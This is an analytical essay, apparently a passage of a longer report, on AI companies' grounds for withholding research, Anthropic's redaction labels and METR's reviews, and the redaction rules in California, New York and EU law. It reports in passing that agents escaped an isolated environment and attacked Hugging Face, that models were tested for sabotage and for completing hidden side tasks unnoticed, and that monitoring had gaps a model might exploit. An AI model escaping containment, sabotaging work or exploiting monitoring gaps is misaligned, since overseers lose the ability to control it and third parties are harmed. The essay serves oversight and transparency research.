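In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments to them.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity when they deal with safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same commitment in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This limit is unusually strict. Wasil and colleagues, for example, would let a safety board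 consider corporate interests.

The undertakings also give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may observe its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's plans, called the rule on directors the most important improvement.

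Money can still influence these decisions. The rule covers directors, not the managers and researchers who would normally review a paper. A director could argue that the mission itself requires revenue, since advanced AI is very expensive to build. The nonprofit also has more to spend on charity when the company does well, because it owns a large stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

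The memorandum does not mention research papers. The committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and its power to halt a release applies to models and AI systems. But the rule on what directors may consider covers safety and security issues across the whole OpenAI enterprise, so it would probably apply if a dispute about a dangerous paper reached them.

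OpenAI's Charter supports that reading. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Charter's clause on publishing less, quoted earlier, gives safety and security as the reason, so the company can hardly say that publication has nothing to do with safety. But if it withholds a paper purely as a trade secret, no safety issue triggers the rule, and directors may consider shareholders as usual. The memorandum doesn't require directors to say whether they are withholding a paper for safety or as a trade secret. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the rule covers.

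The evidence on how OpenAI has applied the undertakings concerns models. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Soon after the restructuring, he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit weakened that criticism. He said the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, its requests for information had delayed others, and the company had not resisted. He seems not to have explained publicly when or why the delays happened.

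The committee has since gained a more independent member. Altman left it in 2024, but in 2025 its three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to tell the company only what it wants to hear. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, his appointment met a deadline in the memorandum about six weeks early, and only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board.

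Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A few part-time directors can ask hard questions about a major model, but they cannot read a large company's draft papers.

An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about whether the directors' rule affects everyday decisions. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants and cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and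 rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesman said California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI's staff kept putting growth first after its directors had promised not to. A company that wants to keep commercial interests out of its review of papers would therefore have to apply that rule to its reviewers as well as its directors.

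OpenAI has also held back a product at some commercial cost. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the head of safety systems about the decision but did not mention the committee. The decision is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show whether the committee, the executives or the safety staff insisted on it.

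### One paper through two reviews

Suppose a company keeps the hazard review of a paper separate from the commercial review. Its researchers build a system that searches widely used software for unknown security flaws, and write a paper about it. They send the draft to a hazard panel with one member from each of the safety, governance and security teams, and two outside experts who own no shares in the company.

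The panel goes through the paper passage by passage. To withhold a passage, it must record who could misuse it and what it would let them do that they can't do already. The panel must also record exactly which words, figures or files it is withholding, what would end the need for secrecy, and when it will check. For instance, it decides that the search tools would help criminals who can run an AI model but couldn't design the search themselves. It withholds the tools for six months so that the people who maintain the software can use them first.

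In the invented company, a records officer then stores the finding as a time-stamped copy that nobody can edit. The panel can change its mind later, but only by adding a dated note. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar archive for entire papers. Scientists would store a dangerous paper in an encrypted, time-stamped repository with a statement of why they had withheld it, and would normally publish both once another team reported the same result.

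The commercial reviewers work next, without seeing the panel's finding. They must decide on every passage as if the panel had cleared it. Otherwise they could let the panel withhold the search tools for safety reasons and never reveal that they also wanted to withhold them for commercial reasons. They receive only a general description of unrepaired flaws, because they don't need the details to judge the effect on the business.

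| Passage | Hazard panel | Commercial reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The system found 60 unknown flaws | Publish | Publish |
| Details of 12 unrepaired flaws | Withhold each until its repair is available | Publish |
| The search tools | Withhold for six months, then check again | Withhold until the company launches a security product |
| A training method that cuts costs by a third | Publish | Withhold as a trade secret |
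| A test in which the company's current product missed most of the flaws | Publish | Publish, although the press office objects |

The panel rejected the race argument for withholding the training method, because only a few large developers could use the method and the panel expected them to discover it soon. The commercial reviewers withheld the method under the commercial label. They overruled the press office because the company's rules do not allow withholding a result to avoid embarrassment.

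The author receives both sets of answers and publishes the paper without the withheld passages, adding the details of each flaw once the maintainer has repaired it. After six months, the maintainers have finished using the search tools and the panel lifts its restriction. The company still withholds the tools because it has not launched its product, but it can no longer cite safety as the reason. If one committee had made a single decision, the company could have kept citing safety indefinitely.

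The author can also appeal. Wasil and colleagues would exempt a paper from delayed release if its researchers could show that the benefits of publishing outweighed the drawbacks. Appeals matter in a two-track review because neither group would naturally argue for the public benefits lost through secrecy (B in the earlier model). Whoever hears the appeal should be required to consider those benefits.

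The company should also keep rejected drafts on file. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020) recommended a record of papers that reviewers had rejected as too risky, including each paper's field and where its authors worked. If a company kept separate records for safety and commercial rejections, it could see whether it withheld papers for safety reasons mainly in fields where it was about to launch products.

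### Objections to separating the reviews

The people who best understand how someone could misuse a system often work on the product, so a hazard panel that excluded them completely would make worse decisions. The biosafety rule allows a person with a conflict of interest to answer questions without voting. Schuett and colleagues similarly suggest inviting non-members to meetings when a board lacks expertise, and Microsoft's ethics committee regularly brings engineers into its working groups. An engineer can still mislead the panel by leaving something out, so the panel needs at least one member who knows enough to notice. Schuett and colleagues add that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a board to do it for them. Whoever writes a draft should therefore also write an account of the hazards before the panel sees it.

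Staffing the panel should be manageable for a large company. If five people each spent two days on each of ten papers a year, the panel would need 100 working days, less than half of one person's working year. But a company with 20 employees may have no separate safety, governance or security team. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board could serve several companies, which would spread the cost and build up expertise. Small companies might reasonably hesitate to show their unpublished methods to a panel that also works for their rivals. They could instead send only the few papers that raise an obvious danger to one outside expert. This would be a weaker firewall, since the founders would choose both the papers and the expert.

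A more basic objection is that somebody has to weigh everything together in the end. Suppose a paper poses a slight danger and would cost the company a modest amount. The hazard panel would clear it and the commercial reviewers might too, whereas a single committee would have withheld it because the two reasons together seemed sufficient. The public loses little from its publication if, as the earlier model assumed, rivals gain roughly what the company loses. The company may still want to withhold the paper to protect itself. Somebody does have to make the final decision, but the chief executive could make it after the two separate reviews, and could withhold the paper as long as the record shows that neither group found its own reason sufficient.

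The hazard panel might also withhold too much. Wasil and colleagues want members with a strong commitment to preventing catastrophes, and such people will tend to be cautious. Like commercial reviewers, they also risk more blame for clearing a paper than for stopping one. Expiry dates, appeals and the choice of voting rule help. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may fail to act if it needs too large a majority. A company can make publication the default when the hazard panel doesn't reach the required majority. For example, it could publish a passage unless at least four of five members vote to withhold it.

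That default would be reckless for something like a method of making a virus more dangerous, so the company might let any one member briefly postpone publication in the most serious cases. Even with such rules, nobody can easily tell whether a panel is too cautious, because nobody sees the harm it prevents. This is a reason to give the panel narrow questions and short deadlines.

Executives can also defeat the firewall in ways that no voting rule prevents. They can cut the panel's budget, promote its more agreeable members, or cancel a project before anyone writes a paper. They can also overrule a finding, and they will probably insist on keeping that power if they answer for the company's decisions. The locked record makes an override harder to disguise, because an executive who withholds a cleared passage would have to give a reason other than safety or contradict the panel in writing.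 But as long as the record stays inside the company, executives can tell the public that they withheld the passage for safety reasons, and only employees will know that the panel disagreed.

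## Labelled redactions and the outside readers who check them

A record of why a company withheld something helps the public only if someone outside the company can read it. Since 2025 Anthropic has tried something close to this. It marks the passages it cuts from certain documents, gives its reasons, and lets the non-profit METR read the full text and comment publicly on the cuts.

The documents are risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. No AI company appears to have opened its withheld research papers to the same kind of check. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, so readers expect the document and can notice a cut, but they have no such sign when a company withholds an entire paper.

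### Anthropic's rules for cutting its own reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and gives four reasons for making them: meeting legal obligations, protecting intellectual property, withholding information that someone could use to cause harm, and protecting a person's privacy.

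Unlike OpenAI's half-sentence about GPT-4, Anthropic's list of reasons for redaction separates safety from commerce. The list has four reasons, and embarrassment is not one of them. But Anthropic says its reasons are "not limited to" these four, and its intellectual property category includes "other confidential business information", which could probably cover an unflattering staff survey.

Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose that each redaction exists. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. Such a note, called a redaction label, lets readers know that a passage is missing and on what ground. Anthropic added the disclosure requirement only in July, but says its previous risk report already met it.

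At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and the company points out that they can object if the public version omits too much. Before July, it had promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It explained the change by its growth and the need to share some very sensitive information with fewer people. That is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now notice a doubtful redaction, and all of them work for the company.

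### When an outsider must see the full text

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

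Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report on a less capable model without being required to get an outside review. METR examined Claude Opus 4.6 in its 2026 reviews. Anthropic had concluded that this model was below the threshold, so it appears to have invited the reviews voluntarily.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can close part of this gap. Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The trust must also approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one. But Anthropic still proposes the names. METR had also sent Anthropic the text of the last of the three reviews described below before version 3.2 took effect.

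Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The August report did contain a review written by Claude. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code for that review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An AI reviewer can read far more than a visiting human. But Anthropic trained the model and controls what it sees, so the model's approval of a redaction would not reassure anyone who already doubted the company.

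Anthropic's rules for human reviewers are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a relative, partner or housemate at Anthropic. The company wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

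The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. Since July, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. A biologist can then review the biology, but perhaps nobody outside the company will notice if a passage cut from one chapter undermines a claim in another.

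### Four tests for a redaction

Reviewers must comment on the redactions as well as the risks. The policy sets four tests for redactions, which cover scope, justification, balance and materiality. METR first used them in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR compared the full report with the version Anthropic planned to publish.

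Scope is the amount and kind of material the company has cut. METR found Anthropic's cuts relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how one generation of models differed from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut, which no reader of the public version could have verified.

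To judge whether redactions are justified, the reviewer asks whether the company's public reasons fit the missing text. Anthropic gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted material fit these reasons and that publishing it would plausibly help competitors. METR did not report how many redactions were made for each reason, so its readers could not tell whether most redactions protected the public or the company.

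The balance test weighs "Anthropic's legitimate interests" against society's interest in transparency. METR thought the redactions were reasonable because publishing the material would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm. The test suits trade secrets, where the company benefits from secrecy and the public loses information. It suits hazards less well, because the public has an interest both in knowing about the danger and in keeping the details from attackers. A reviewer who knows the AI business well may still be bad at weighing those two public interests.

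To judge materiality, the reviewer asks whether the redactions matter to any disagreement with the report's claims. One group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. It contained Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR accepted that the figures should stay secret but asked Anthropic to summarise them. The published report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods. Readers could therefore learn what kind of evidence had been withheld, although METR could not verify the estimate.

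Materiality may be the most useful test for research papers because it does not require guessing motives. When Google's scientists removed a passage on copyright and privacy law from their paper on leaked training data, an outside reader could have usefully reported, whatever Google's reason, that the paper no longer covered an important consequence of its findings.

None of the four tests shows which reason led a company to cut a passage. The passage may contain a real trade secret that the company would have published if the passage had not also been embarrassing. METR could check whether the stated reason fitted the text, but the materials it listed did not include a record of who had asked for each cut. A reviewer would need such a record to detect a stated reason that was true but did not affect the decision.

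### Five redactions in March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) allowed a more detailed check, because Anthropic had given each redaction its own footnote. Anthropic made five redactions in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety.

METR accepted the four intellectual property labels overall. It agreed that one of the passages was commercially sensitive, but found that it contained no intellectual property. Intellectual property usually means something a rival could copy, such as a training method, while commercially sensitive information could also be a customer's name, a contract price or a poor result that might put buyers off. METR could not reveal what the passage contained, and it did not suggest that Anthropic was hiding anything embarrassing. But if one label covers both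 kinds of information, a company could use it to hide an embarrassing result. Separate labels for trade secrets and other commercial information would make this harder.

METR would also have changed the safety label to "public safety and operational security". Operational security presumably means the company's own defences. A company that conceals how it guards its systems may protect the public from a thief who wants a dangerous model, but it also protects itself. METR's wording is more accurate because it includes both purposes, though readers still would not know how much each counted.

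Anthropic faced a similar choice in its August 2026 report, and described some weaknesses in its monitoring of AI systems only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The hazard is plausible, because a model that learned about gaps in its supervision might exploit them. A company also has a reputational reason not to publicize weak monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, called the decision reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency". The post also reported that a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system earlier in the year and had found several new vulnerabilities. Someone with that experience could judge whether the public summary understated the problem.

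METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in the March report would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding. But it also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. A company's own reviewers have little reason to volunteer such a finding. It was only advice, though, since neither METR nor any other reviewer can make Anthropic restore a passage.

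### Evidence that never reached the report

Redaction labels cover only text that someone wrote into a report and then removed, so a fact the company left out of the first draft gets no label. METR acknowledged in March that Anthropic had privately told it various things that were not in the report, and that METR had not assessed whether each omission was appropriate.

Some of those omissions were important. Anthropic had used a set of experiments called SHADE-Arena to test whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors. In another case, METR dropped a criticism after Anthropic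 privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. METR reported that it had received an explanation but didn't say what it was.

The limits of labelling were clearer in May, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees. METR again did not review whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

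The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Five employees first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without serious trouble.

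A reader who counted redactions would have rated the May document as fully open. The same could happen with research papers. If a company drops an awkward experiment before anyone writes a draft, a reviewer who compares the draft with the published paper will find no difference, so the reviewer also has to ask what else the researchers tried.

METR asks such questions with what it calls an assurance checklist. It lists assumptions that, if false, would make its assessment wrong, and the company confirms or corrects each one. One assumption concerned training pressure on a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI had wanted to avoid with o1 so that it could monitor the model's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and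 revised its report.

The checklist caught what seems to have been an honest mistake, but it would work less well against a company that lied. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the official answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Who approves the reviewer's own text

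Under the July policy, outside reviewers must protect confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic conducted the review.

METR had worked under less favourable terms. In 2025 it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked its review before publication but changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. METR explained that the parties were still testing the process, and said it wanted to limit companies to redaction in future. Anthropic never used the veto, but its check led METR to reword one minor criticism in March to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor.

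A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. The drug companies that could approve researchers' manuscripts had the same influence. METR's agreement reduced this danger by letting METR announce that it was reviewing a report, so readers would have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing. METR could also indicate if Anthropic had redacted its text. Its harsh verdict in May suggests that the veto did not intimidate it much.

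Companies can also weaken a review by correcting a report before the public sees the criticism. The corrections improve the report, but readers may then underestimate how many problems the outside reviewer found. METR therefore published two versions of its March review, one of the report as it first received it and one of the revised text. It had dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones because of the revisions. METR (2026) advises people to read the review of the original.

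METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 also went through a review before publication. In an online comment, Sato, who works at METR, said that METR had redacted details about OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers therefore had to trust METR's reading of answers they could not see in full.

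Sato's comment identifies the missing material but does not give the ground for withholding each item. The reasoning extracts could have been commercially valuable, since OpenAI had cited competition when it hid o1's reasoning, or they could have contained something unsafe to publish. Readers would not have had to guess if each item had been labelled with its ground.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then decide which unpublished evidence it might disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. These terms let a company keep facts confidential without letting it rewrite METR's conclusions, though it could still distort the picture by releasing reassuring evidence and withholding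 the rest. METR addressed this concern by stating at the top of the report that, apart from cuts noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR used a similar statement in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR.

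A statement of this kind covers materiality but not the company's motives, and it cannot cover material that the investigators never saw. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a post about the investigation that OpenAI had defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, so the investigators seem to have considered some earlier events. Still, a company that can choose the dates can exclude inconvenient material without redacting anything. A commenter on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. They wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

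METR had published a proposal for such investigations in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also accepted that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts faster. Six days at OpenAI is closer to that narrower inquiry than to a full investigation.

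According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also tested some models, including DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement. Such testing can preserve some independence, but a reviewer can't judge redactions without the company's help, because only the company can supply the missing text. The reviewer therefore always has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

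### A sealed reason, published later

Some reasons for secrecy are too sensitive to publish at once, even in general terms. Wasil and colleagues propose an archive of withheld papers, where researchers give their reason in a "security statement". The statement stays sealed with the paper until another team reports a similar finding. If none does within a set time, the researchers can choose to publish anyway.

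The proposal is partly meant to let scientists claim credit for a discovery without spreading it. Wasil and colleagues compare it to how Robert Hooke announced his law of springs. He published it as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv", that others couldn't easily read but he could later unscramble to prove he had found the law first.

A company can use a computer to calculate a short code from a document, then publish the code and keep the document private. When it later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. If the document is only a short statement, the company should add random characters to it before calculating the code. Otherwise an outsider could calculate the codes for "safety" and "trade secret" and see which one matched.

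A sealed statement could help outsiders because the company has to choose its reason before it knows which one will look best. Suppose a company withholds a cheaper training method and seals a statement that gives only commercial reasons. Two years later, a rival publishes the method, and politicians have become worried about AI. The company cannot then claim that it withheld the method to protect the public.

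The seal proves when the company wrote the statement, but not that the statement was honest. A company could also seal two statements about the same paper, one citing safety and one citing competition, and later open the more convenient one. An outside registrar could prevent this by accepting only one statement for each paper. The registrar would also have to decide when another team's result was similar enough to the withheld paper to justify breaking the seal. The company has little reason to admit the similarity, and nobody else knows what the paper contains.

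Wasil and colleagues designed the statement for papers that could be dangerous. To distinguish safety from trade secrecy, a company would have to file one for every paper it withheld, including those withheld only for commercial reasons. If it filed statements only for dangerous papers, the archive would make the company look more public-spirited than it was.

### When the reason gives the hazard away

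Publishing the precise reason for withholding a paper can be as dangerous as publishing the paper. For example, a company might discover that an unusual way of phrasing requests defeats the safeguards on every major AI model. If it gave this as its reason for withholding a paper, attackers would know what to try.

A bare label can also help an attacker. In a risk report, the label usually reveals little, because the surrounding text already shows what the missing passage is about. But if a company has withheld a whole paper, the label may be the first sign that the result exists. Knowing that a method works can save others months of failed attempts, whether they want to attack someone or build a competing product. Rules written for risk reports would therefore need some changes before companies applied them to papers.

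The table compares what a company could disclose about a withheld paper.

| What the company discloses | What outsiders could check | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly number of papers withheld on each ground | Whether safety claims are becoming more common | Little, unless the numbers are very small |
| The ground and research field of each paper | Whether safety claims cluster around new products | Where a dangerous or valuable result exists |
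| A general reason for each paper | Whether the reason is plausible | What kind of method works |
| A precise reason for each paper | Whether the reason justifies secrecy | Possibly the hazard itself |

A company can combine three measures by publishing the yearly numbers, giving an outside reviewer the paper with the precise reason, and sealing a copy of that reason for later. The reviewer then reports whether the precise reason supports the public label. Even this might disclose too much about the most dangerous biological research, where each additional reader is a serious risk. For that research, a government body with secure facilities would be a better reviewer than a non-profit with a shared messaging channel.

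A company might also want to put a commercial label on a dangerous paper, because attackers pay less attention to trade secrets. That could protect the public in one case, but it would make every other label less trustworthy. A neutral label, such as "reason given to the reviewer", would hide the reason without lying about it. The reviewer should publish how often each company uses this label, since companies would otherwise have little reason to use any other.

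METR took about ten weeks to examine Anthropic's first risk report. Outsiders could not examine every withheld paper that closely, but they could check a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company withholds 50 papers in a year and gives the wrong ground for five of them. A reviewer who read ten papers at random would have a 69% chance of seeing at least one of the five. The company could not predict which papers the reviewer would pick, so it would have a reason to label every paper honestly. But the reviewer would have to draw the sample from a complete list of withheld papers, and the company would have to start that list when projects begin, before anyone has a reason to leave one out.

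## Laws that make an organisation justify its secrecy

Anthropic labels the passages it cuts because its own policy requires it to, and the company can rewrite that policy. A law could impose the same duty on every developer. It could make an organisation name its ground for secrecy, support that ground with evidence, submit to a check and accept an end date for the secrecy, though few laws do all four.

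The AI rules in California, New York and the European Union cover documents about model safety, not research papers. Older American rules on chemicals and government secrets don't cover AI papers either, but officials have applied them long enough to show what happens when organisations must justify secrecy.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths by helping someone make a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with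 each new model.

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years.

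This list is closed, and it does not include embarrassment. It also leaves out confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret, which Anthropic's own policy allows the company to cut. When METR found that one passage in Anthropic's March 2026 report was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, the finding had no legal consequence. In a document that SB 53 governs, Anthropic would have needed to show that the passage was a trade secret. It might have succeeded, because a price or a customer list can qualify. The California list also separates a developer's own cybersecurity from public safety, a distinction that METR had to suggest to Anthropic.

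SB 53 does not assign anyone to compare the redacted text with the original. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Attorney General does not automatically receive the unredacted document, so an investigation would probably have to start with a tip from an employee.

SB 53 protects such tips if they come from employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Those employees may well know if their company has cited public safety to cut a passage they thought was harmless to publish. A product manager who asked for the cut would know more about the motive, but SB 53's new protections would not cover that manager, though California's general whistleblower law might.

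SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule by using a safety label it knew to be false, but probably not by using a true one that wasn't the decisive reason for the secrecy.

Like Anthropic's own labels, the duty to justify redactions does not cover anything a company leaves out of its first draft. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft of the law required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. The auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols and might not have looked at redactions. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and replaced public risk assessments for models in internal use with confidential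 summaries for the state. The public therefore has no document about those models in which it could notice a redaction.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is nearly identical to California's. The governor signed the amendment in March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

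New York may still end up with a stronger rule. The act is implemented by an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write regulations, consider further publication requirements and require developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably use those powers to ask for unredacted text, but it doesn't have to. The state's attorney general, not the office, can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act exempts academic research on AI models at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

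The five footnoted cuts in Anthropic's March 2026 report show what a company could publish to meet the California and New York clauses. Anthropic wrote the footnotes under its own policy, so they are not evidence of how companies comply with either law. But they show that a company can give its reason for a cut without revealing what it removed.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can comply by following a voluntary code or another method, and the European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

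The safety rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require a company that signs the code to give the EU's AI Office its safety framework without redactions. The company must also provide a report on each model, usually by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact this report only if national security law requires it.

European officials can read text that Californian officials might never see, but the public gets much less. Companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove material to protect safety measures, security measures or "sensitive commercial information". The code does not require them to mark a removal or give the reason for it, so European citizens may not know that anything is missing. It also does not require the AI Office to decide whether each removal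 was justified, or to publish its view.

The model report also covers some of the research that companies keep from competitors. If a development materially changes the risks, the company must give the AI Office relevant information about it. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a new architecture that makes computing much more efficient, or a training technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites. Both would be useful to a competitor. Under the code, they count as relevant to safety because they could change what other developers can build, which is also the premise of the race argument.

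Under this arrangement, a company can cite trade secrecy to withhold a method from rivals, but not from a regulator that must protect confidential information. The company could therefore keep its commercial advantage while letting an outsider examine its safety claim. But the AI Office would receive a summary or description of the method, not necessarily the paper that a researcher wanted to publish.

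The code also presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. That rule concerns models, but a company could make the same executive responsible for reviewing papers for hazards.

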